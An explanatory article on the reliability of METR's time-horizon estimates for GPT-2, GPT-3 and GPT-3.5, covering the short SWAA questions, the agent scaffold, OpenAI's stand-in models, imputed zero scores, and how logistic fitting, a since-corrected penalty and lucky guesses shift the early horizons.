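# How Reliable Are the Time Horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and Other Early Language Models?

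## What is a time horizon, and why does the trend start with models that manage only seconds?

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 with a chart showing the horizons of leading models rising steadily from 2019 onward. The chart begins with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019, which has a horizon of about two seconds.

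METR wanted a single scale for comparing models released many years apart. Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, do not provide one. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP), Rein, a METR researcher, explained that models do badly on a benchmark when it is new and approach full marks some time later, after which it can no longer distinguish between good models. Comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2025 therefore means using two different tests and guessing how much harder the newer one is. The time humans take to complete a task can serve as a common unit for both very easy and very hard tasks.

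A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a person, not how long the model works. That person is a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor new to the project, rather than someone who works on it every day. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

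### From timed people to a fitted curve

The measurement is based on how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 97 came from a collection called HCAST and take between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench and are research engineering problems that take an expert about eight hours each. The remaining 66 were new tasks that METR called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person between about one and 30 seconds. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A task of just under an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rule from examples alone.

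For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. It took the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so two people who need 10 and 40 minutes give a task length of 20 minutes, rather than the 25 an ordinary average would give. Completion times tend to have a long tail of slow attempts, and the geometric mean keeps one slow worker from dominating the result. For the 21 tasks that nobody had completed under proper conditions, researchers estimated the length themselves. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks in a purpose-built web application that stopped the clock when they chose an answer, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead.

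Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. A language model on its own only produces text, so for the longer tasks it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, passes back the results and lets it act in steps.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results, using the formula

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task, and t is the task's length, measured as the human time from the first step. METR estimates the two unknowns, h and β, separately for each model. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Large positive numbers give a probability near 1, and large negative numbers give one near 0.

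When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, the bracket becomes zero whatever the value of β, and σ(0) = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The time horizon, h, is therefore the task length at which the fitted probability of success is exactly 50%. The other unknown, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula becomes p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). For example, if a model has a horizon of 40 minutes and a β of 1, its fitted success rate is 80% on a 10-minute task and 20% on a 160-minute task. If β is 2, those rates are 94% and 6%.

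The same formula gives the horizon for any other success rate p. In a March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) writes it as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% is h(1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1. With a β in that range, the success rate falls rather gradually as tasks get longer, so a model with a one-hour horizon still fails a fair number of ten-minute tasks and completes a few that take most of a working day.

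A model with a 50% success rate at its horizon can still succeed every time on some tasks of about that length and fail every time on others. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When fitting the curve, METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another. Each task in a family of n similar tasks counts for 1/√n, so four variants of one puzzle together count as two tasks. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software looked for the values of h and β that made the observed successes and failures most probable, but also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of β, which made every curve somewhat too shallow. METR found that this mistake tended to lower the time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong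 ones. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

### From horizons to a doubling time

A second fit turns the separate horizons into a trend. METR takes the leading models of each period, plots the logarithm of each one's time horizon against its release date, and draws the straight line that minimises the squared vertical distances to the points:

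log h = a + b × (release date).

On a logarithmic scale, equal steps upward multiply the time horizon by equal factors, so a straight line means exponential growth. With base-2 logarithms, an increase of one unit is one doubling, the slope b is the number of doublings per day, and 1/b is the doubling time in days. In the current version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, horizons grow about 3.4-fold in a year.

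In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. It calls the original suite and estimates TH1 and the revised versions TH1.1. With models from 2025 included, the trend since 2019 has a doubling time of 196 days in both versions, though METR reused the TH1 values for the three oldest models in TH1.1.

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are the only models on the trend line that were released before 2023. The web page *AI Doubling Rate* reproduces METR's TH1 data for them. The table compares them with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and METR measured on TH1.1.

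| Model | Release date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 36.3 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so their horizons come from later substitutes, though the dates are those of the original models. All three early figures predate the correction of March 2026.

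The time horizon grows about 18,000-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, or a little over 14 doublings. The upper figure is much less precise than a value in minutes suggests. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though even the bottom of that range is some 8,000 times GPT-2's horizon. Horizons have since grown further. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, drew on a report in The Information and wrote that the update puts recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at tasks that take a human about a working week.

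At the other end of the scale, a two-second task involves barely any work. In one SWAA question, the model must pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and the right answer is credentials.txt. Rein told AXRP that GPT-2 gets this question right, and that he would bet some older models could too.

### Why METR went back to 2019

METR did not set out to measure GPT-2. Its exploratory work, as Kwa and colleagues describe it, covered nine models released in 2023 and 2024 and used only HCAST and RE-Bench. Time horizons on those tasks doubled about every six months. But just two of the nine models dated from 2023, the whole data set spanned about two years and five doublings, and the error bars were very wide. Worse, the answer depended on where the line began. With the 2024 models alone the doubling time fell to about three months, and an extrapolation that halves or doubles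 with the choice of starting year is of little use. (Rein's recollection differs slightly: he remembers a first graph from December 2024 with only that year's models and a four-month doubling time, and then the question of whether the trend extended backwards.)

More years of data would make the trend line more reliable, and only older models could provide them. HCAST could not measure those models because even its easiest tasks, which take a person about a minute, were too hard for them. Statisticians call this problem a floor effect. When a test is too difficult for those who take it, scores cluster at or near the lowest possible value, and the differences between them disappear. If a class of seven-year-olds took a university calculus exam, for example, nearly every child would score zero, including one who was far ahead of the others in arithmetic.

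To fix this, METR wrote easier questions, called the SWAA tasks. They reduced the shortest task in the suite from a minute to under two seconds, which let METR estimate time horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extended the trend from two years to six. METR wrote the tasks without looking at how any model performed on them, to avoid tailoring the questions to the result.

The longer trend line therefore depends on three models that METR added later, along with a new set of very short tasks it wrote for the purpose. These models' scores may not reflect what they could do. GPT-2 completes text and was never meant to operate tools. It "totally, totally flops" in the scaffold METR uses for modern models, as Rein told AXRP, so METR had to test it by a different method. Results also depend on elicitation, the prompting, scaffolding and tuning that people use to get a model to show what it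 can do. Better elicitation can raise a model's score without making it more capable, just as a worked example can help a pupil who knows how to divide but is confused by a quiz's instructions.

If the early scores are too low, the left end of the trend line would be lower than it should be, while the right end would stay where it is. The line would then be too steep and the doubling time too short, so METR's trend would overstate how fast AI has improved. Nine of the twelve leading models in the paper's trend date from 2023 or later, which leaves GPT-2 and GPT-3 far from most of the others. A point whose date is far from the rest has high leverage, meaning that it can change the slope of the fitted line more than a point near the middle can.

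Kwa and colleagues say they trust the slope more than any single horizon, and their reasoning is sound for most errors, because the models share them. An unusually easy sample of tasks, for example, raises every model's horizon together, which shifts the trend line without changing its slope. But errors that affect only three old models, such as bad test conditions or many zero scores, would not cancel out of the slope.

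Forecasts change far more when the slope is wrong than when every horizon is off by the same factor. The paper's example starts from o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024 with a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, would take about eight more doublings, which is 4.8 years at an earlier estimate of 218 days per doubling. That date would slip by 0.6 years if all horizons were really half as long as measured, but by 4.8 years if the doubling time were really twice as long.

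One can test the suspicion by replacing a doubtful early point with a better estimate or by removing it, then fitting the line again. Raising GPT-2's horizon always makes the line flatter, but removing GPT-2 can make it flatter or steeper, depending on whether its point lay below or above the line fitted to the other models.

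## How were GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 tested?

METR tested the early models differently on short and long tasks. On the single-step SWAA questions, a model received a text prompt and returned an answer without tools. On the longer tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench, it worked inside an agent scaffold with access to tools. Nearly all the early models' successes came from SWAA, so their horizons of 2, 9 and 36 seconds mostly reflect how well they answered short text questions.

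Kwa and colleagues explicitly made an exception for SWAA, which used only "a simple prompting scaffold", and none of its questions requires the model to operate anything. Summaries of METR's work tend to leave this out. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for instance, says that most models run in METR's standard agent scaffold, modular-public, and describes SWAA as a set of small tasks "that involve operating computer software". This account is right about the longer tasks but not about SWAA. METR gave GPT-2 no tools, so critics cannot attribute its two-second horizon to trouble using them.

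### SWAA questions and their prompt

The idea behind SWAA is that longer work consists partly of very small steps. For example, a programmer fixing a bug has to decide which file to open and know the next word in a line of code. Simple benchmarks for language models already existed, such as LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But METR wanted questions that were closer to software work and used skills that its longer tasks also need.

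The 66 questions fall into five families, three of them multiple choice:

- File selection: pick the file that fits a description, or the one worth opening at a given moment.
- Alert triage: decide which of a company's teams ought to look into a warning.
- Request routing: choose what to do when a request comes in.
- Code completion: fill in a single missing word of code.
- Arithmetic: solve a simple sum, either on its own or as a word problem about software.

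The password question described earlier is a file selection task. Its four options are credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py and launcher_win.exe. There are no actual files to open, so a model only needs to know what "credentials" means and what people usually put in files with such names.

METR asked the models these questions with a few-shot prompt, which shows several solved examples before the real question. GPT-2 needs a prompt like this because OpenAI trained it only to continue text, so it may well follow a bare question with another question or the rest of an imaginary quiz. If the prompt already contains several questions, each followed by the number of the correct option, the most likely continuation after the last question is another number. METR used the same simple approach on SWAA for later models, so comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4 on these questions is fair as far as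 tools are concerned.

METR's staff wrote 71 questions blind, then dropped five that more than one human tester had failed. They developed the few-shot prompt on a separate set of practice tasks. Tuning it on the test questions would have made the scores too high.

These precautions had limits. The researchers did not know how a model would do on a particular question, but they chose the general level of difficulty with the early models in mind. Kwa and colleagues explain that they concentrated on tasks of 2 to 15 seconds in order to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amy Deng, who created most of the questions, also collected the models' results on them, so the two roles were not separate. Neither limit seems serious. Any test has to be pitched at roughly the level of those who take it, and writing the questions before running the models prevents the more obvious kind of bias. A larger uncertainty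 is that 66 questions in five families are a small sample of everything a programmer does in a few seconds. Another set of three-second questions, written just as honestly, could have been a good deal easier or harder for GPT-2.

### The agent scaffold for longer tasks

Unlike a question with four options, a task such as writing and debugging a program cannot fit into one prompt. For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR ran most models of the period, including its versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, in modular-public, a scaffold that lets a model run Python code and Linux commands in Bash.

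The scaffold runs the model in a loop. The model reads the task and the instructions for the tools, may reason in writing about what to do, and then produces a single command. The scaffold executes the command and adds the output, including any error message, to the text that the model reads before producing its next command. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. In the data-conversion task mentioned earlier, an agent might print the example files, write a script, run it, see that it fails on one example and correct it. According to METR's documentation for agent developers, METR's agents share code for a Python session that stays open between steps, so a value computed in one step can still be there in the next.

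METR developed the scaffold on tasks outside HCAST and did not adapt it to individual tasks. The scaffold required each command to have the tool's name in angle brackets before it and a matching closing tag after it. When a reply contained no valid command, the scaffold sent a reminder of the format. Modern models rarely have trouble with this format, but the GPT-3 version sometimes got it wrong even after the reminder.

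GPT-2 could not use the scaffold. Its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. The tool instructions, the task description and the record of earlier steps all have to fit in that space. Modular-public does some simple trimming to keep the text within a model's limit, but Kwa and colleagues judged GPT-2 incompatible with it. The paper reports no runs of GPT-2 in the scaffold, so Rein's remark on AXRP that it flops there is imprecise.

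METR instead entered a zero for GPT-2 on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. These imputed zeros cover 104 of the 170 tasks, or about 61%. The justification is that the GPT-3 version, a far more capable model, attempted the longer tasks and scored zero. GPT-2 is very unlikely to complete a task of several minutes that GPT-3 could not even begin, so the zeros are probably close to what a real test would have found. They are still an assumption based on GPT-3's result, and GPT-3 could not properly use the scaffold it was tested with. The paper reports that leaving out the imputed zeros makes a negligible difference to its results, and the next section explains the statistical reason.

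### What the models scored

Kwa and colleagues report the following success rates, where 1.00 means success on every attempt. The last row shows the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the first model in METR's trend that could do a fair number of the longer tasks.

| Model in the trend | Model that METR ran | SWAA | HCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 0.40 | not run; zeros entered |
| GPT-3 | davinci-002 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
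| GPT-3.5 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 | gpt-4-0314 | 0.98 | 0.23 |

SWAA separates the three early models well. Scores rise by 25 percentage points from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and by another 30 to GPT-3.5, although part of GPT-2's 40% must come from lucky guesses on the questions with four options. GPT-3.5 leaves almost no room for improvement, and GPT-4 gains only three points. HCAST, by contrast, barely separates GPT-3 from GPT-3.5 but shows a large difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

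All the successes behind the time horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 therefore come from SWAA. GPT-3.5 answers nearly every question that takes a person a few seconds and fails nearly every task that takes minutes. Its horizon of 36 seconds lies in between, where METR had hardly any tasks. SWAA stops at about 30 seconds and most of its questions are much shorter, while HCAST consists mainly of tasks longer than four minutes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this gap limits how well they can measure horizons in that range. The 36-second figure is where a smooth curve, drawn between near-complete success on short tasks and near-complete failure on long ones, crosses 50%. Nobody observed GPT-3.5 succeeding half the time on tasks of about that length.

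The test conditions also change in that gap. Below it, a model answers a prompt with worked examples, while above it the same model has to run an agent loop in the correct format. The fall from 95% to 1% therefore combines the effects of longer tasks and a different test format, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributes. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates at the boundary between the two suites. The few longer tasks that GPT-3.5 completed were also among the tidier ones. METR rated its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-3 scored zero on the messier part.

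### The stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Of the three models, METR could test only GPT-2 in its original form, because OpenAI had published it for anyone to download. OpenAI offered GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 only through its API, an online service that lets developers send text to a model, and had withdrawn the originals by the time METR did its work. METR instead used two later models, davinci-002 for GPT-3 (originally called davinci in the API) and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for GPT-3.5 (which had been available as code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002).

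In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues justify using the originals' release dates by stating that OpenAI advertises the substitutes as having equivalent performance.

OpenAI's own notices support a weaker claim. *GPT-4 API general availability*, the July 2023 announcement of the retirement plan, listed which new model would replace each old one from 4 January 2024. It described gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as "trained similarly to text-davinci-003" and as a drop-in replacement in the older version of the API, meaning that developers could switch to it without rewriting their software. The announcement did not promise equal scores.

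The list gives another reason for caution, because several models of unequal ability share one replacement. OpenAI named davinci-002 as the successor to both davinci and curie, a smaller and cheaper GPT-3 model. It named gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the successor to everything from text-ada-001, the smallest of its instruction-following models, to text-davinci-003, the most advanced. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's running record of retirements, now recommends gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini as the replacement for davinci-002, though neither is equivalent to a GPT-3 model. A replacement is the model OpenAI wants its customers to use next, and it need not match the ability of the model it replaces.

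What is public about the two substitutes shows that they are different models from the originals:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date used by METR | 28 May 2020 | 15 March 2022 |
| Stand-in | davinci-002 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |
| Release of the stand-in | 22 August 2023 | September 2023 |
| Stand-in's knowledge cutoff | September 2021 | September 2021 |
| Stand-in follows instructions | not trained to | trained to |

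The August date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, which announced that davinci-002 was available as a replacement for the older base models. The September date comes from a third-party catalogue, LLM Reference's *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Instruct)*. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page gives the model a knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training text ends) more than a year after the original GPT-3 came out, so OpenAI must have trained it on text that could not have been in the original's training data.

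Plotting the substitutes at the older dates is still the better choice, because METR's trend follows the leading models of each period. With a horizon of nine seconds, davinci-002 was far behind the leading models when it was released in August 2023. GPT-4 had come out five months earlier, and the best models could already do some tasks that take people several minutes. But the older date is only right if the substitute performs like the model that came out on that date.

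If a stand-in is stronger than the original model, its point on METR's chart is too high, which makes the trend line too flat, so METR understates the speed of progress. Bad test conditions may have had the opposite effect by making the early scores too low. A weaker stand-in would also make the point too low, adding to any error from the test conditions.

The evidence suggests that the stand-in for GPT-3.5 is too strong. Besides OpenAI's remark about similar training, Microsoft's catalogue page *gpt-35-turbo-16k* describes GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct as having "similar capabilities to text-davinci-003". Microsoft also sells access to these models. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in November 2022, about eight and a half months after the date METR uses for GPT-3.5. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days, horizons grow about 2.4-fold in that time. If the stand-in matches the November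 model and progress between the two dates followed the trend, the GPT-3.5 of March 2022 had a horizon closer to 15 seconds than 36. This is only a rough illustration, and OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct* page describes the stand-in more vaguely, as having "similar capabilities as GPT-3 era models", which could cover more than two years of releases.

It is less clear whether davinci-002 is stronger or weaker than the original GPT-3. Newer training text and three more years of experience in training such models would probably make it better, perhaps especially on questions about files and code. Its context window is also larger than the original's, which held about 2,000 tokens, so the original would have had even less room to work in the scaffold. However, davinci-002's lower price could mean that it is a smaller model, which might be weaker. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for davinci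 but $2 for davinci-002, the same as it had charged for the smaller curie. The lower price could also come from more efficient hardware and software, and OpenAI had plenty of both by 2023. On balance, davinci-002 seems more likely to be somewhat too strong a stand-in than too weak, though a direct comparison on SWAA would be far better evidence.

Such a comparison is no longer possible, because the original GPT-3 has been unavailable since January 2024. The two stand-ins have now been shut down too. OpenAI scheduled their shutdown for 28 September 2026, and neither is on its November 2026 list of upcoming retirements. The standard API doesn't accept requests for a model that has been shut down, though OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated access after that date. According to its time-horizon page, METR has published its analysis code and raw data, so anyone can refit the curves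 from the recorded successes and failures. But most researchers who want to try a new prompt or a better scaffold on the early models can now do so only with GPT-2.

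## What can be measured when a model fails almost every task?

Most of METR's results for the early models are failures, and GPT-2's failures include 104 imputed zeros. How can METR use these results to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time?

### The limits of a zero

A failure is like a reading at the bottom mark of a thermometer whose scale stops at −20 °C. The temperature is −20 °C or lower, but nobody can tell −21 from −60. Statisticians call such a reading censored because it limits the true value on only one side.

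Suppose a model attempts 20 unrelated four-minute tasks and fails them all. A model with a true success rate of 14% would do that about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably below 14%. If β is 1, a 14% success rate at four minutes corresponds to a horizon of 39 seconds. The failures therefore make a longer horizon unlikely, but they are compatible with horizons as different as 36 seconds and a hundredth of a second.

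The logistic fit has the same limitation. When every result is a failure, a shorter horizon h always makes the results more probable, so the estimate keeps falling towards zero without reaching a best value.

METR adapted its method from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, describes a common version in which every student has an ability score, every question has a difficulty and a measure of how well it separates strong students from weak ones, and a single fit estimates them all. A student who gets everything wrong has no finite ability score in such a model. In the standard formula, the information a question gives about a student's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the student's chance of answering correctly. This is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and falls to about 0.01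 when p is 1%.

Kwa and colleagues likewise conclude that measuring a time horizon accurately requires many tasks of about that length that the model completes about half the time. Only SWAA has such tasks for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but recent models' horizons change by less than 10% when METR drops its 66 questions from the fit.

Sixty-six questions is a small sample, and METR's repeated attempts add less information than their number suggests, because a model tends to get the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. If we count each question once, GPT-2's score of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about ±12 percentage points. With a β of 1, that margin alone allows a horizon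 from about 1.4 to 4 seconds.

### Why GPT-2's imputed zeros hardly move its horizon

In a logistic fit, each result pushes the estimate of log h up or down in proportion to S − p, where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and p is the probability of success that the curve already gives the task. The fit settles where the upward and downward pushes balance. A failure therefore lowers the estimate in proportion to p, and has almost no effect when p is close to 0.

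With GPT-2's horizon of 2.4 seconds and a β of 1, a failure on a 2.4-second question pulls the horizon down with a force of 0.5. On a four-minute task, which is 100 times as long, the curve gives a 1% chance of success, so a failure pulls with a force of 0.01. At one hour the force is 0.0007. If the 104 longer tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between four minutes and 16 hours, failing all of them would pull with a combined force of about 0.2, less than a single failure on a 2.4-second question.

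Failures on tasks close to a model's horizon affect the fitted curve more than failures on tasks far beyond it. In *How to game the METR plot*, the blogger shash42 (2025) points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of just under an hour, solved no tasks in the range from two to four hours. With a β of 1, the curve would give it a 24% chance on a three-hour task, so each of those failures shifts the fit. According to shash42, they pulled the curve below the 95% confidence interval of the success rates observed between half an hour and two hours. The blogger suspects that the two-to-four-hour range contained only six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests.

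GPT-2's zeros can still affect β. If its success rate fell only gradually between short and long SWAA questions, a curve fitted to SWAA alone would be shallow and would predict a fair number of successes on tasks of several minutes. Including the zeros on those tasks would make the curve steeper and shift the point where it crosses 50%.

Two invented sets of results show how much this can matter. In both, half of the SWAA questions take two seconds and half take eight, and the average score is 40%, the same as GPT-2's. METR gives similar tasks less weight, so SWAA's 66 questions, which fall into five families, count for at most as much as 18 unrelated tasks. The example therefore gives SWAA a total weight of 18 and the longer tasks a total weight of 70.

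| Success at 2 s | Success at 8 s | Fit to SWAA alone | Fit with the zeros added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 25% | h = 2.5 s, β = 0.94 | h = 2.6 s, β = 1.13 |
| 45% | 35% | h = 1.0 s, β = 0.30 | h = 2.3 s, β = 0.89 |

Including the hundred failures lengthens the horizon in both cases. The curve has to become steeper to get close to zero by four minutes while still matching the SWAA scores, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. The horizon grows by about 5% if success already falls steeply within SWAA, and more than doubles if it falls gently.

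Kwa and colleagues found that the imputed zeros had a negligible effect, but they give no horizon for GPT-2 without them. The first row would be the simplest explanation for their finding. The second could also be compatible with it, because a change from one second to two is small on a trend that covers several thousandfold growth. In either case, GPT-2's 80% horizon is less reliable because it depends directly on β. In the first row, adding the zeros raises it by about a third, from 0.56 to 0.76 seconds.

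One remedy is to estimate a single slope, β, for all models instead of one for each. METR tried this in its March 2026 post and tested each version of the fit on task families it had left out. The shared slope predicted the missing results best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with a different split of the data, and the shared slope did best on 11 of their 12 measures. With a shared slope, a model with few successes takes its β largely from models with many, leaving little for its own zero scores to determine. Nguyen and Fithian also fitted more flexible curves. For the weakest AI systems, these differed from the ordinary logistic curve mainly in the tail, where success is rare, and much less near the 50% point.

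### The gap between 30 seconds and four minutes

GPT-2 and GPT-3 have horizons well inside SWAA's range, but GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds falls in the gap between the two suites. The gap runs from 30 seconds to four minutes, an eightfold range, and METR had very few tasks there to test GPT-3.5 on. If success dropped sharply somewhere in the gap, the true horizon could be 35 seconds or three minutes and the scores on either side would look much the same.

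A simplified fit to two points shows roughly how much GPT-3.5's estimated time horizon depends on a few wrong answers to SWAA questions, which it nearly always gets right. The fit assumes that a typical SWAA question takes five seconds and a typical HCAST task takes 30 minutes, and it uses GPT-3.5's success rates of 95% and 1%. The logistic curve through those points crosses 50% at about 50 seconds. If the SWAA score were 98%, which takes only two more correct answers out of 66, the curve would cross at 74 seconds. At 90%, it would cross at 34 seconds.

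Rare successes on long tasks matter just as much. When the curve gives a task a 1% chance of success, one success pulls the horizon up as strongly as 99 failures at the same length pull it down. In the two-point fit, raising the HCAST score from 1% to 2% lengthens the horizon from 50 to 63 seconds. So GPT-3.5's few completed HCAST tasks influence its horizon far more than GPT-2's 104 zero scores influence GPT-2's.

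METR also timed people differently on the two sides of the gap. On SWAA, the clock started only after people had read the general instructions, while HCAST times included reading instructions and working out how to submit. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that these activities took between a quarter and three quarters of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. An eight-minute task might therefore contain only two to six minutes of actual work. If METR subtracted that overhead, GPT-3.5's failures would begin at shorter lengths and its horizon would probably shrink.

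METR's fit assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship, tasks between about two and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rose fairly steadily elsewhere. A straight line across the gap is thus a convenient assumption, and the shortest HCAST tasks are a poor place to anchor it. GPT-3's horizon has the best support of the three early ones because its stand-in got 65% on SWAA and the horizon falls within the range of SWAA question lengths.

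### The penalty that flattened the curves

Fits with few informative results can also produce extreme slopes. If a model answered every question under ten seconds and failed everything longer, the likelihood would keep rising as β grew, and the best curve would be a vertical step. GPT-3.5 comes fairly close to this, with its 95% on one side of the gap and 1% on the other. Statisticians often prevent extreme slopes with regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values.

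The penalty that METR corrected in March 2026 was of this kind. According to its post that month, the original software chose h and β to maximise

C × Σ w[S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)] − β²,

where S is now the success rate on a task, w is the task's weight and C was set to 10. The sum is largest when the curve matches the results, and the last term rewards small values of β. A higher C gives the data more say. The penalty is technically still in the code, but with C now at 100,000 it has no practical effect.

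A flatter curve shortens a weak model's horizon because it must still stay low across the many long tasks the model fails. If a curve with a β of 1 predicts 1% success on four-minute tasks, it crosses 50% at 2.4 seconds. With a β of 0.9, it must cross at 1.5 seconds to predict the same 1%. In a real fit, the SWAA scores limit most of that shift, but the horizon still gets shorter. Flattening a strong model's curve lengthens its horizon, because the curve must stay high across many easy tasks.

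In its post, METR gave no corrected horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, though it noted that the correction had a larger effect on earlier models' 80% horizons. METR had not retested the three in January 2026 because they would have needed major changes to the scaffold. Their published horizons still include the penalty, so they are probably slightly too short. In an earlier sensitivity analysis, Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty twentyfold and found that the fitted trend barely changed.

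### How much of GPT-2's horizon is luck?

An ordinary logistic curve approaches zero on hard tasks. On a question with four options, success never falls much below 25%, because a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Exam statisticians handle this with a three-parameter model, which adds a guessing floor c to the curve:

p = c + (1 − c)σ(β(log h − log t)).

The formula assumes that a model either solves a task, with the probability given by the logistic curve, or guesses and is right with probability c. This changes h to the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of solving the task without guessing. If c is 0.25, the model's observed success rate at that length is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%.

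Observed success crosses 50% where p = 1/2. At that point the logistic part equals (1/2 − c)/(1 − c), which is 1/3 when c is 0.25. A probability of 1/3 means odds of one to two, so, with natural logarithms, (t/h)^β = 2 and t = h × 2^(1/β). The crossing is at twice h if β is 1 and at about 3.2 times h if β is 0.6.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β on the original task suite at roughly 0.6, with task length measured in doublings. That is equivalent to 0.87 in natural logarithms, which places the crossing at about 2.2 times h.

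Kwa and colleagues set the guessing floor, c, to zero for every task, although they acknowledge that some SWAA questions have a 25% chance of a correct guess. They say this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not meaningfully change the results. It makes sense that GPT-3.5 is unaffected, since it rarely needs to guess on SWAA and the longer tasks are not multiple choice. In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR did account for guessing, setting c to 1/n for questions with n options and to zero for free responses.

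The effect on GPT-2 is smaller than the full calculation suggests, because only three of the five SWAA families are multiple choice. If those families make up three fifths of the questions at every length, and each of their questions has four options, the average floor from guessing is 15%. The table shows how far observed success exceeds h with that floor.

| β (natural logarithms) | All questions have four options | Three in five have four options |
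|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 × h | 1.4 × h |
| 0.87 | 2.2 × h | 1.5 × h |
| 0.6 | 3.2 × h | 1.8 × h |

Dividing the published horizons by the middle value of the last column gives about 1.6 seconds for GPT-2 and 5.9 seconds for GPT-3. These figures are rough because a model that guesses may not score exactly 25%. Partial knowledge may let it rule out one or two options and score higher when guessing among the rest. A model that always picks the first option may score above or below 25%, depending on where the right answers are.

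METR's formula would give a time horizon even to a program that picked options at random in the simplified test used for the imputed zeros. That horizon would be about 0.8 seconds if every question had four options, or 0.3 seconds if three in five did. GPT-2's horizon of 2.4 seconds is at least three times as long, so luck cannot account for most of it.

Whether METR should correct for lucky guesses depends on what a horizon is meant to measure. Nguyen and Fithian define it as the task length at which the average success rate is 50%, regardless of how the successes come about. By that definition, a lucky answer counts like any other, and the 2.4-second horizon needs no correction. One could also argue that a worker who opens the right file by guessing has still completed the task.

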